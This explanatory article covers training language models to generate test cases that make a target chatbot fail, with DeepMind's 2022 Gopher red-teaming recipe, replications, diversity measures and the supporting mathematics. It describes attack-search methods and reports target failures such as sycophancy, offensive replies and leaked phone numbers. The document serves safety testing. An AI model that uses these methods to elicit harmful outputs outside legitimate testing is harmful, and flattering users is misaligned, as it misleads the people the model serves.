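# Training a Test-Case Generator to Find Failures in a Target Model

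## The generator, the target and the judge

Red teaming a language model means looking for inputs that make it behave badly, so that its developers can fix the problem before users encounter it. People can do this by hand, or researchers can train a second language model, the *generator*, to do it. The generator writes inputs, called *test cases*, and the model under test, called the *target model*, answers them. A *judge*, which may be a classifier, a short program or another language model, decides whether each answer counts as a failure. Training makes the generator better at finding test cases that the target handles badly. The *failure rate* is the share of test cases on which the judge records a failure.

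The main reason to search for failures before release is that a released model handles far more requests than a test can include. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can behave safely throughout a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Suppose one request in a million triggers a failure. A test of 10,000 requests drawn from the same traffic has about a 1% chance of including at least one such request, while a billion requests after release would include about a thousand.

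Hand-written tests do better than random traffic because people aim them at likely weak spots, but they are limited by the testers' imagination and budget. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) says the cost of human testers limits both the number and the variety of failures found. A fixed collection of attacks also becomes less useful once developers train a model to resist it, because the model can overfit to those patterns and remain vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason OpenAI trains its own generator.

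In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers sensed that the model was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout. A trained generator would not have caught this failure unless someone had first built a judge that scores sycophancy.

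### The loop and its objective

Training a generator repeats four steps.

1. The generator, which assigns a probability $p(x)$ to every possible text, writes a test case $x$.
2. The target model reads $x$ and produces an answer $y$, drawn from its own distribution $p_t(y \mid x)$.
3. The judge returns a number $r(x,y)$, which is high when $y$ is a failure.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the generator so that test cases with high scores become more probable.

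The first three steps alone already find failures; the fourth makes the next batch of test cases better than the last. The judge can be very simple. Perez and colleagues give as examples a classifier that predicts whether a reply is offensive and a Python function that checks whether it contains a social security number. (In practice the generator also reads a prompt $z$, for instance an instruction to write questions, so the full notation would be $p(x \mid z)$.)

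The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected value of the judge's score over the test cases that the generator writes:

$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p,\;y\sim p_t(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

$J$ is the average score the judge would give over many test cases written by the generator and run through the target. If the judge returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, $J$ is the expected failure rate. If the judge returns a probability, $J$ is an average probability, and calculating a failure rate also requires a threshold.

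Suppose a generator can write only three questions, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The target fails on A 10% of the time, on B never, and on C 60% of the time. The sum is then $J = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.17$. Moving probability from A and B to C raises $J$, up to a maximum of 0.6 when the generator writes only C.

Real generators have billions of parameters, so the algorithm needs a gradient: the direction in which a small change of the parameters $\theta$ raises $J$ fastest. One might expect that gradient to run backwards through the judge and the target, which would require access to the internals of both. It doesn't. Written out, $J$ is a sum over all $x$ and $y$ of the product $p_\theta(x)\,p_t(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$, and only the first factor depends on $\theta$. Since $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x) = p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$,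 the gradient becomes an average that samples can estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

The algorithm differentiates the generator's own log-probabilities and multiplies the result by a number, and it makes no difference how that number was produced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the general version, in which the workings of the environment drop out of the gradient for the same reason. Here the target and the judge are the environment, so both can be black boxes. The target might sit behind a commercial interface that returns only text, and the judge might be a program with no gradient.

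Black-box methods differ in how much access to the target they need. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains generators to make a target produce an exact string, using the log-probability the target assigns to that string as the reward. This needs no gradients from the target, but it does need token probabilities, which a text-only interface would not supply.

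The estimate is also noisy because it comes from a limited number of samples, and it gets noisier when rewards are sparse. If the target fails on one test case in a thousand and the judge scores the rest zero, 999 of every thousand samples add nothing to the average above. A generator that almost never finds failures at first may not improve for a long time, so it helps to start from one that already finds them occasionally.

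An older approach uses the target's gradients to find *universal adversarial triggers*, short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they accompany. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes a search that starts with a sequence of fixed length, computes how the loss for the desired output changes with each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model), swaps in tokens that should lower the loss according to the gradient, and repeats. The search uses no second language model, but it needs white-box access, meaning access to the target's parameters. It does not favour readable text, so the results tend to look like gibberish. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, regard such strings as useful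 for finding the limits of a model's robustness but unlike anything a real user would type, even a hostile one. Li and colleagues add that gibberish is easy to detect and block.

Whether the strings also work on other models is less clear. Wallace and colleagues list poor transfer as a weakness of these methods, while Beutel and colleagues cite work in which sequences found on open models also worked, to a non-trivial extent, on commercial ones. Gradient search and a trained generator differ more clearly in access and readability. They also differ in how much computation each new target output takes. A gradient search starts afresh for each output the tester wants to elicit, whereas a generator that takes the desired behaviour as part of its prompt does most of its searching once, during training, and afterwards only has to write.

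### Ways of changing the generator

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model further on chosen examples, raising the probability it assigns to each token in them given the preceding tokens. In the loop, the examples are test cases that have already made the target fail, so the generator learns to write similar ones.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model with scores rather than examples to copy. The model produces an output and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert illustrates the vocabulary with an untrained thermostat that reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature. The *reward* is that point. The *policy* is the rule that turns a temperature reading into a choice, or more generally into a probability for each possible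 choice. Training adjusts the policy so that it earns points more often. In the loop, the generator is the policy, writing a test case is the choice, and the reward is the judge's score, often with other terms added. Reinforcement learning lets the generator move beyond the successful test cases already collected, since any new one that works will earn reward.

It also lets the generator wander off into text that no person would write, if such text happens to score well. The usual restraint is a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

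$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, the generator as it stood before reinforcement learning. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the generator puts more probability on texts that are improbable under the reference model. If the trained generator always wrote the same question, and that question had a probability of one in a million under the reference model, the divergence would be $\ln 10^6$, or about 13.8. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the objective as the expected score minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. The penalty is meant to keep test cases close to natural language, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a departure from the reference model.

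Many red-teaming systems prompt a model instead of training it to find failures. In Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, researchers write seed instructions describing the scenarios and behaviours they want to test. For each instruction, an "auditor" model makes a plan and interacts with the target, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has run Petri on every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The auditor can react to what the target does within a conversation, but the judge's scores do not change the auditor's parameters. Its ability to provoke failures therefore comes only from its general training and the instructions.

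How much training adds over prompting will depend on the models and the task. In the *GPT-Red* experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared the two on scenarios from a 2025 contest in prompt injection, the practice of planting instructions in material that a model reads while working. GPT-5.5, prompted to write a single attack, roughly matched the human contestants, and it did better when it could try attacks on the target first. The trained generator succeeded in far more of the scenarios than GPT-5.5 did in either setup. Prompting still has a clear advantage in speed, because a new kind of test takes a few minutes of writing instead of a training run.

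### Failure rate against coverage

A developer wants a generator that makes the target fail often and in many different ways. Failures should be frequent because a test case that never causes one is wasted effort, and because real adversaries will be persistent. They should also be varied, since a thousand rewordings of one successful question give a high failure rate but may lead the developer to repair only one fault.

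The objective $J$ rewards only the first. We can add to the toy generator a fourth question, D, on which the target also fails 60% of the time, but because of an unrelated fault. $J$ is 0.6 whether the generator writes only C, only D, or any mixture of the two, so discovering D doesn't increase $J$ once the generator has C. Hong and colleagues report that, in practice, training finds a few effective test cases, reinforces them, and soon produces little else, leaving equally effective alternatives unexplored. Beutel and colleagues contrast this with prompting, which produces varied test cases that are each much less likely to work. DeepMind's 2022 experiment had already measured the same trade-off across several ways of producing test cases.

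Nobody can measure coverage directly, because that would require a complete list of the inputs on which the target fails. Researchers instead measure the variety of the generator's output, which is a weaker property. Hong and colleagues observe that a small set of very dissimilar test cases counts as diverse but can still miss most of the target's failures.

The most common measure of variety in wording is *Self-BLEU*. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to detect text generators that had collapsed into repeating themselves. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts how many short runs of words a sentence shares with a set of reference sentences. Self-BLEU scores each generated sentence against all the others and averages the results, so a high score means low variety. For example, "What is your favourite song?" contains four two-word runs and shares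 three of them with "What is your favourite film?". It shares none with "Which tune do you like best?", which means nearly the same thing.

*Embedding distance* is meant to catch that last pair. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, the embedding $\phi(x)$, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then serves as a measure of similarity:

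$$\cos(x,x')=\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x')\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles; one minus the cosine gives a distance. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, made such comparisons fast enough for large collections. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours with BERT, an earlier language model that had to process every pair together, and about five seconds with their embeddings. This speed matters because a generator produces thousands of test cases during training. Papers commonly report embedding distance alongside Self-BLEU, but *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) cautions that test cases with distant embeddings may still use the same style of attack or expose the same kind of risk.

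## The 2022 recipe: supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning

Perez and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University introduced the method in February 2022. They cited Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 within 16 hours of launch, as a cautionary example. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed the one that hostile users exploited to make Tay send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers.

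An earlier system for learning to write test cases needed about 50,000 handwritten examples. Perez and colleagues needed no handwritten examples because a language model wrote the test cases and a classifier picked out those that worked. People had still done a good deal of the work earlier, in the conversations used to train the classifier to recognize what counts as offensive.

### Three versions of Gopher

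DeepMind used versions of Gopher, a language model it had finished the year before, for all three roles. The target was the largest version, with 280 billion parameters, set up as a chatbot. Gopher by itself only continues text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher's training, includes examples showing that it might follow a bare question with a diary entry or something like a blog post. To make Gopher act as a chatbot, DeepMind put a fixed passage before every conversation. The passage describes a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant that avoids offensive language and may decline some questions, and it begins a sample dialogue. The chatbot had no further safety training.

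DeepMind had already tested this chatbot by feeding it a fixed list of toxic questions and measuring the toxicity of the replies, which is an easier test than a generator that searches for weak spots. Without the passage, larger versions of Gopher responded to toxic text with more toxicity than smaller ones did, but *Scaling Language Models* reports that this trend disappeared when the passage was included.

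The generator was again the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, without the chatbot passage. Geoffrey Irving, who supervised the research, explained the choice in an interview with Filan (2022), *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. He said that a good attacker should know a lot about its target, and that a model attacking a copy of itself has the same knowledge and ability as its target. His team had not tried Chinchilla, DeepMind's next language model, as the generator for comparison.

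The team built the judge by fine-tuning a 1.4-billion-parameter Gopher on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which Xu, Ju and colleagues collected at Facebook for *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). Crowdworkers held 14-turn conversations with several chatbots, tried to goad them into unsafe replies, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other workers then checked the labels. The dataset has 5,784 conversations with 78,874 utterances. About 40% of the utterances are offensive, and humans wrote two thirds of those.

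The judge takes a reply and the conversation before it and returns a probability $r(x,y)$ that the reply is offensive. A reply that scores 0.5 or more counts as a failure. Perez and colleagues also tried off-the-shelf classifiers such as Perspective API, a public toxicity-scoring service, but found them inaccurate because they did not use the preceding dialogue.

### From raw samples to a refitted generator

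The first stage, *zero-shot* generation, uses no training or examples. The team gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list, headed "List of questions to ask someone", and had it write the first item. They cut each sample after its first question mark, discarded those without one, and continued until they had 500,000 different questions. Most were small talk about jobs, family or hobbies. The chatbot answered all of them, and the judge flagged 3.7% of the answers, which gave 18,444 failing test cases.

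In the second stage, *stochastic few-shot* generation, the prompt also contains five earlier questions as the first items of the list, so that Gopher continues with something similar. The procedure draws these five at random from the zero-shot pool, with a preference for questions that had worked:

$$P(\text{draw } x)\propto e^{r(x,y)/T},\qquad T=0.1$$

The *temperature* $T$ controls how strong the preference is. At 0.1, a question whose reply scored 0.9 is $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, times as likely to appear in the prompt as one whose reply scored 0.1. If every failing question scored 0.9 and every other question 0.05, the failing questions, 3.7% of the pool, would make up 99.5% of the examples drawn. The five examples change from one prompt to the next, which keeps the output fairly varied. The failure rate rises to 7.7%.

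Neither of these stages changes the generator's parameters. The third stage, supervised learning, does. It returns to the 18,444 failing zero-shot questions, sets aside a tenth for validation, and fine-tunes Gopher to give the rest a higher probability:

$$\max_\theta\sum_{x\in F}\log p_\theta(x\mid z)$$

Here $F$ is the set of failing questions used for training and $z$ is the zero-shot prompt. This is *refitting*, which means fine-tuning the generator on test cases that have already caused failures. Perez and colleagues made only one pass, or *epoch*, through the data, which they say was to preserve diversity and avoid overfitting. With about 16,600 questions in batches of 64, that comes to roughly 260 updates. Further passes would have raised the probability of those particular questions, but the aim was to get new questions of the same kind. They also kept the updates small, choosing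 from five learning rates the one with the lowest loss on the validation questions.

The refitted generator's questions made the target model fail 8.7% of the time, barely more often than the few-shot method's, and they were more alike. Few-shot prompting also takes less compute, so it would be preferable on these results alone, but refitting produces a changed model that reinforcement learning can start from. A generator that succeeds 8.7% of the time gives reinforcement learning more than twice as many successes to learn from as one that succeeds 3.7% of the time.

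### The reinforcement learning stage

The fourth stage uses *advantage actor-critic*, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The actor is the generator. The critic is a small network on top of the generator's last layer, and after every token it predicts the reward that the finished question will earn. Training then weights each token by the difference between the actual reward $R$ and the critic's prediction $V$:

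$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\bigl(R-V(x_{<t})\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

If the critic predicts a reward of 0.3 and the question receives 2.3, the difference is 2.0 and the question's tokens become more likely. If the reward is 0.1, they become slightly less likely. Subtracting the prediction leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes the gradient estimate less noisy when the critic is reasonably good.

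The reward is a transformed version of the judge's probability, with a fixed penalty for malformed output:

$$R=\begin{cases}-\log\bigl(1-r(x,y)\bigr)&\text{if the test case is a question}\\-3&\text{if it contains no question mark}\end{cases}$$

Because of the logarithm, the reward rises steeply as $r$ approaches 1. A reply with $r=0.5$ gets a reward of 0.69, one with $r=0.9$ gets 2.3, and one with $r=0.99$ gets 4.6, so going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much reward as going from 0 to 0.9. Perez and colleagues describe the goal as raising the expected value of $r$, but this reward favours questions that occasionally make the judge almost certain. A question whose replies score 0.99 half the time and 0 otherwise gets an average reward of 2.3, while a question whose replies always score 0.8 gets only 1.6, even though its failure rate is twice as high.

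The KL penalty holds the generator near its starting point, so the reference model here is the refitted Gopher from stage three, not the original. A single number $\alpha$ divides the weight between the two parts of the loss:

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{A2C}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{A2C}}$ is the actor-critic loss, which falls as reward rises. The team tried $\alpha$ at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. The balance between reward and penalty depends on the ratio $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which corresponds roughly to the penalty weight $\beta$ in the usual notation. This ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.54 to 0.43, so the penalty weight is about a third lower at $\alpha = 0.3$ than at $\alpha = 0.4$.

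To fit training into memory, the team froze the first 64 of Gopher's 80 layers and trained only the rest, on batches of 16 questions. Irving told Filan that they reused DeepMind's existing code for reinforcement learning from human preferences. They replaced the usual reward model, which imitates human ratings, with a procedure that runs the target on the question and scores its answer. This worked with only a little tuning.

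### Failure rates and variety

To compare the methods' questions with ones people wrote, Perez and colleagues took 2,598 conversation-opening questions from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data and scored the same number from each method. They computed Self-BLEU by comparing each question with 1,000 others. A higher value means less variety.

| Source of the questions | Failure rate (%) | Self-BLEU | Questions themselves judged offensive (%) |
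|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 42.3 | 2.3 |
| Few-shot, $T=0.1$ | 7.7 | 44.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7 | 49.8 | 9.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.4$ | 13.9 | 51.8 | 13.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.35$ | 27.7 | 79.3 | 19.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.3$ | 42.3 | 84.4 | 18.9 |
| Human crowdworkers | 11.7 | 48.5 | 35.6 |

Each stage raised the failure rate and lowered the variety. The trade-off was good at $\alpha=0.4$, where the failure rate rose by more than half over the refitted generator while Self-BLEU rose by only two points. Loosening the penalty to $\alpha=0.35$ then doubled the failure rate but raised Self-BLEU by more than 27 points. The methods ranked in the same order on three other measures of variety. The share of distinct three-word sequences, for example, fell from 70.5% for zero-shot questions to 23.3% at $\alpha=0.3$.

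At $\alpha=0.3$, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". These questions asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, and the chatbot tended to accept the premise and name something improper, such as spying on people. The same question already appears among the failing zero-shot samples, in a cluster about acting without rules or consequences. Reinforcement learning made it more frequent until it displaced most other questions.

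Only 22% of the questions lacked the word. Even if all of those had caused failures, questions about invisibility would still account for 20 percentage points of the 42.3% failure rate, and their true share is probably much larger. Fixing the chatbot's answers to this one question might therefore cut the failure rate by half or more without correcting its other faults.

Perez and colleagues describe the questions in the human row as similar in difficulty and diversity to those generated at $\alpha=0.4$, but the two sets were produced under different conditions. The crowdworkers wrote their questions for other chatbots, as the opening lines of conversations in which they had seven turns to get a bad reply. Some of these openings are plain greetings. The generator was trained against the chatbot it was attacking and had only one turn to succeed. The comparison therefore shows that the generator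 beat a stock of existing human questions, which is useful if such a stock is the alternative. It is weak evidence of how well people would have done if they had practised on Gopher.

The trained generators contributed little to diagnosing the chatbot's faults. The team instead sorted the 18,444 zero-shot questions that made the chatbot fail into 100 clusters by meaning, and found that it went along with dubious premises and became vulgar when asked about embarrassing moments. The team also listed the phrases that most often marked an offensive reply, and traced one recurring joke about dyslexic people to the training data, where it occurred 546 times. One possible fix is to remove such passages before the next training run. DeepMind's summary of the work, also by Perez and colleagues, lists others, including blocking certain phrases, adding an example of good behaviour to the chatbot's prompt,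 and training the model to make its original bad answer less likely.

The searches for other kinds of harm also relied on prompting. A program checked the chatbot's replies to the same 500,000 questions and found 1,709 that contained 13 consecutive words from the training data. With a new prompt, the generator wrote 100,000 questions asking for phone numbers, and 3,206 of the answers contained one. Of the 2,790 different numbers, 479 were in the training data, including helplines that the chatbot gave out in the wrong context. In another experiment, Gopher wrote names of social groups and question templates to put them in, and the chatbot spoke offensively about some groups much more often than others. In a fourth, Gopher played the user for whole conversations, and the chatbot's replies tended to become more offensive as the dialogue went on, especially after one offensive reply.

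Perez and colleagues applied supervised and reinforcement learning only to offensive language. Their results support the idea that language models can find many kinds of failure in other language models, but their evidence that *training* the generator helps comes from one kind of failure, one target and one judge.

### How far to trust the 42.3%

The classifier that supplied the reward also produced the failure rates in the table. The rise from 8.7% to 42.3% therefore shows that the generator got better at eliciting replies that this classifier labels offensive. The target model may really have given more offensive replies, or part of the rise may come from harmless replies that the classifier mislabels. Human labels on the final replies, or a second classifier not used in training, would help separate these explanations, but Perez and colleagues report neither for these rates.

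On the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, the classifier was right 84.5% of the time, about the same as the 85.1% of the classifier by Xu and colleagues. Perez and colleagues preferred their own because it had a much higher F1 score, 87.5 against 80.8. (F1 for a class combines the share of cases assigned to it that belong there with the share of cases belonging there that the classifier catches.) This comparison seems flawed. With errors on 15.5% of the utterances, an F1 of 87.5 requires correctly identified members of the class to make up about 54% of the data, but only about 40% of the utterances are offensive. Most likely, 87.5 is the score for *safe* utterances. In that case, the score for offensive ones is about 80, and the new classifier was about as good as the old one.

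Classifier errors matter most when failures are rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, more than half of the 3.7% in the zero-shot row would be false alarms.

Irving told Filan that the method doesn't need a good detector, only one that misses few real failures. A developer can set the threshold so that the detector flags anything doubtful, then have people review the much smaller set of flagged cases. This argument is convincing for the first two stages, where the detector works as a filter and a false alarm takes someone a minute to check. It is less convincing for reinforcement learning, because rewarding false alarms trains the generator to write more questions like the ones that caused them.

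Another concern is that the generator may simply have learned to be offensive. Offensive questions tend to draw offensive replies, and the last column of the table shows that the trained generators asked more of them. In the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, a human trying to provoke the chatbot always speaks first, and the humans' odd-numbered turns are offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbots' turns. The classifier had learned this pattern, so it was biased toward judging any opening line offensive. To correct for this, the team inserted "Hello" before each question, which moved the question to an even-numbered turn and reduced the share judged offensive by a factor of 3.5.

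The corrected figures make it possible to calculate separate failure rates. With few-shot generation, about 35% of offensive questions drew an offensive reply, compared with under 6% of inoffensive ones. So rudeness helps a lot. It doesn't explain the whole improvement, however, because inoffensive questions became more effective as well. They caused a failure about 3% of the time with zero-shot generation and about 10% of the time with reinforcement learning at $\alpha=0.4$. (The paper attaches the numbers behind that 10% to $\alpha=0.3$, but they add up only with the other figures for 0.4.)

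At $\alpha=0.3$, at least 29% of the inoffensive questions, which include those about invisibility, drew offensive replies. Offensive questions made up 18.9% of the total, so even if every one of them had drawn an offensive reply, the inoffensive questions would still have had to account for more than 23 points of the 42.3% offensive-reply rate.

The human questions were offensive almost twice as often as those from any of the trained generators, but they caused fewer failures than those from any of the reinforcement-learning runs. Perez and colleagues interpret this as evidence that human and generated questions test for different kinds of failures. Their phrase lists support this interpretation, since 37 of the 100 phrases most typical of offensive replies never occurred in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data.

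### The recipe on smaller models

Few groups in 2022 could fine-tune a model with 280 billion parameters. Perez and colleagues tried a 7-billion-parameter Gopher as the generator for the two prompting stages and found it just as useful. Its zero-shot questions made the target model fail 4.3% of the time. Few-shot prompting raised this to 9.8% at $T=0.1$ and 13.4% at $T=0.001$. The wording stayed about as varied, with hardly any change in Self-BLEU, but the share of offensive questions rose from 4.8% to 36.1%, so the generator was relying much more on provocation.

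Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated all four stages on public models, with some advice from Perez. The generator was GPT-2 Large (about 770 million parameters), the main target was Facebook's BlenderBot, and the judge was the original Bot-Adversarial Dialogue classifier. For reinforcement learning they used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a related algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. They multiplied the logarithmic reward by three and applied a KL penalty.

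The DeepMind team fine-tuned its generator only on zero-shot questions that made the target model fail. Srivastava and colleagues did this too, but they also fine-tuned a second generator on few-shot questions that made the target fail, and then ran reinforcement learning from each generator.

| Stage | Failure rate (%) | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.67 | 37.00 |
| Few-shot | 14.7 | 39.48 |
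| Supervised, on zero-shot failures | 3.71 | 45.02 |
| Supervised, on few-shot failures | 42.05 | 50.96 |
| Reinforcement learning after zero-shot refitting | 4.15 | 38.81 |
| Reinforcement learning after few-shot refitting | 68.91 | 59.48 |

Under the original recipe, reinforcement learning barely improved the generator, which started with a 3.71% success rate and gained less than half a percentage point. A generator that started at 42% gained 27 points. One would expect this if reinforcement learning needs a reasonable supply of early successes, but the comparison rests on single figures without error bars, and the two starting generators also differed in what they asked about. The results do suggest that the choice of examples for refitting, which made a far bigger difference here than the reinforcement learning that followed, deserves more attention than it got in 2022.

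The narrowing also returned, with the same sexual word appearing in 83% of the questions generated in the more successful run. Srivastava and colleagues traced the bias to the few-shot questions, which already used the word often. They acknowledge that a generator focused on sexual content does not help find problems such as gender bias or racial prejudice. Two other dialogue models showed a similar trend, with failure rates of 74.5% and 44.9% after the strongest training. A second classifier, which detects sensitive topics such as drugs, politics and religion, flagged 34.5% of BlenderBot's replies to zero-shot questions and 81.3% of its replies to questions from the most heavily trained generator.

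*HarmBench* (2024), a standardised comparison of attack methods, lists all four stages but leaves supervised and reinforcement learning out of its experiments. But the tendency for attacks to become less varied has recurred in much newer models. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter generator with a reward for success alone, while also updating the target to resist it. In each of three runs, the attacks became more successful, and their spread for any given harmful behaviour fell to between 61% and 63% of the untrained generator's.

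## What each kind of update does to the generator

In DeepMind's 2022 experiment, refitting the generator roughly doubled the share of its questions that made the target model fail. Reinforcement learning raised that share much further, but most of the generator's questions became versions of one question. A short calculation explains much of both results.

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the judge records a failure when the target model answers test case $x$. The target samples its answers, so it may fail on a test case once and handle it well the next time. This means $f(x)$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

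In an invented example, loosely modelled on the Gopher questions, a generator writes small talk 90% of the time, and the target fails on 2% of it. Another 9% of the questions are about embarrassing moments, and the target fails on 20% of them. The last 1% are about what the target would do if it were invisible, and the target fails on 80% of them. The overall failure rate is 4.4%, since $0.90\times0.02+0.09\times0.20+0.01\times0.80=0.044$.

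### Refitting

Let $p_0$ be the generator before refitting. A test case gets into the training set if the generator writes it, which has probability $p_0(x)$, and the target then fails on it, which has probability $f(x)$. The training set therefore contains each test case in proportion to $p_0(x)f(x)$. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the generator towards the distribution of its training data, and a perfect fit would reproduce that distribution:

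$$p_1(x)=\frac{p_0(x)f(x)}{F_0},\qquad F_0=\sum_x p_0(x)f(x)$$

$F_0$ is the old failure rate, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. If the tester samples from $p_1$, collects the failures and refits again, every test case picks up another factor of $f(x)$. After $k$ rounds,

$$p_k(x)\propto p_0(x)\,f(x)^k$$

In the example, small talk and embarrassing moments each contribute 0.018 to the failure rate of 0.044, and invisibility contributes 0.008. A perfectly refitted generator would therefore devote 41% of its questions to small talk, 41% to embarrassing moments and 18% to invisibility. Its failure rate would be about 24%. A second round of refitting would raise the rate to 56% and a third to 73%, when 88% of the questions would be about invisibility.

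The new failure rate has a simple form:

$$F_1=\frac{\sum_x p_0(x)f(x)^2}{\sum_x p_0(x)f(x)}=F_0+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{F_0}$$

Refitting helps only to the extent that some test cases work better than others. If every question made the target fail 4.4% of the time, the successful questions would be a random sample of all questions, and copying them would not improve the generator. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for models retrained on outputs that users picked. Each round raises the average of the exponentiated reward by at least an amount proportional to its variance. In the limit, only the outputs with the highest reward remain.

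Refitting helped Gopher much less than it helped the generator in the example. Gopher's questions may have differed less in how well they worked, and the single pass of small updates presumably left the fit far from perfect.

Researchers call the repeated cycle *expert iteration*. The name comes from game-playing programs, in which a search procedure finds better moves than the model would choose unaided, and the model then learns to imitate this "expert". With language models, sampling many outputs and discarding the bad ones usually replaces the search. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure. Here it alternates between reweighting the model's current distribution by the reward and fitting the model to the reweighted distribution.

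Each round can start by fine-tuning either the latest model or the original one. With a perfect fit the choice would make no difference, because the training data alone would determine $p_k$. Real fits are imperfect, and the errors can accumulate. Singh and colleagues went back to the original model every round, which gave about the same performance on the training task as continuing from the latest model, and much better performance on related tasks. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, call this resetting crucial. Their gains on school mathematics problems levelled off after two rounds when they began with a fine-tuned model, and after four when they began with a pretrained one.

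### Where refitting and reinforcement learning part ways

Suppose the reward is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the target's answers, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

Refitting maximises the average log-probability of the successful test cases, and the gradient of that is

$$\nabla_\theta S=\frac{1}{F_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\left[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

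Before the first update, $p_\theta$ and $p_0$ are the same distribution, so the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The refitting gradient is longer by a factor of $1/F_0$, about 23 in the example, because it averages over only the successful test cases. The policy gradient averages over all test cases, including the 95.6% that contribute zero.

At the second step, refitting keeps using the samples it drew from $p_0$, while reinforcement learning draws new ones from the generator it has just changed. Singh and colleagues call this the main distinction between the two approaches. Refitting therefore stops at $p_1$ unless someone starts another round. The plain policy gradient continues until all the probability is on the test cases with the highest $f(x)$.

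Reinforcement learning can also use negative weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a range of training methods in a common form that multiplies each output's log-probability gradient by a weight. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the weight is always 1. When an algorithm subtracts an average or predicted reward from the actual reward, unsuccessful outputs get negative weights, so the model learns from them as well.

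### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty gives reinforcement learning a stopping point of its own. Let $r(x)$ be the average reward for test case $x$, which equals $f(x)$ when the reward is 0 or 1, and let $p_0$ now stand for the reference model. Training tries to maximise

$$J_\beta(p)=\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

To find the best $p$, define a candidate distribution

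$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective makes the $p_0$ terms cancel:

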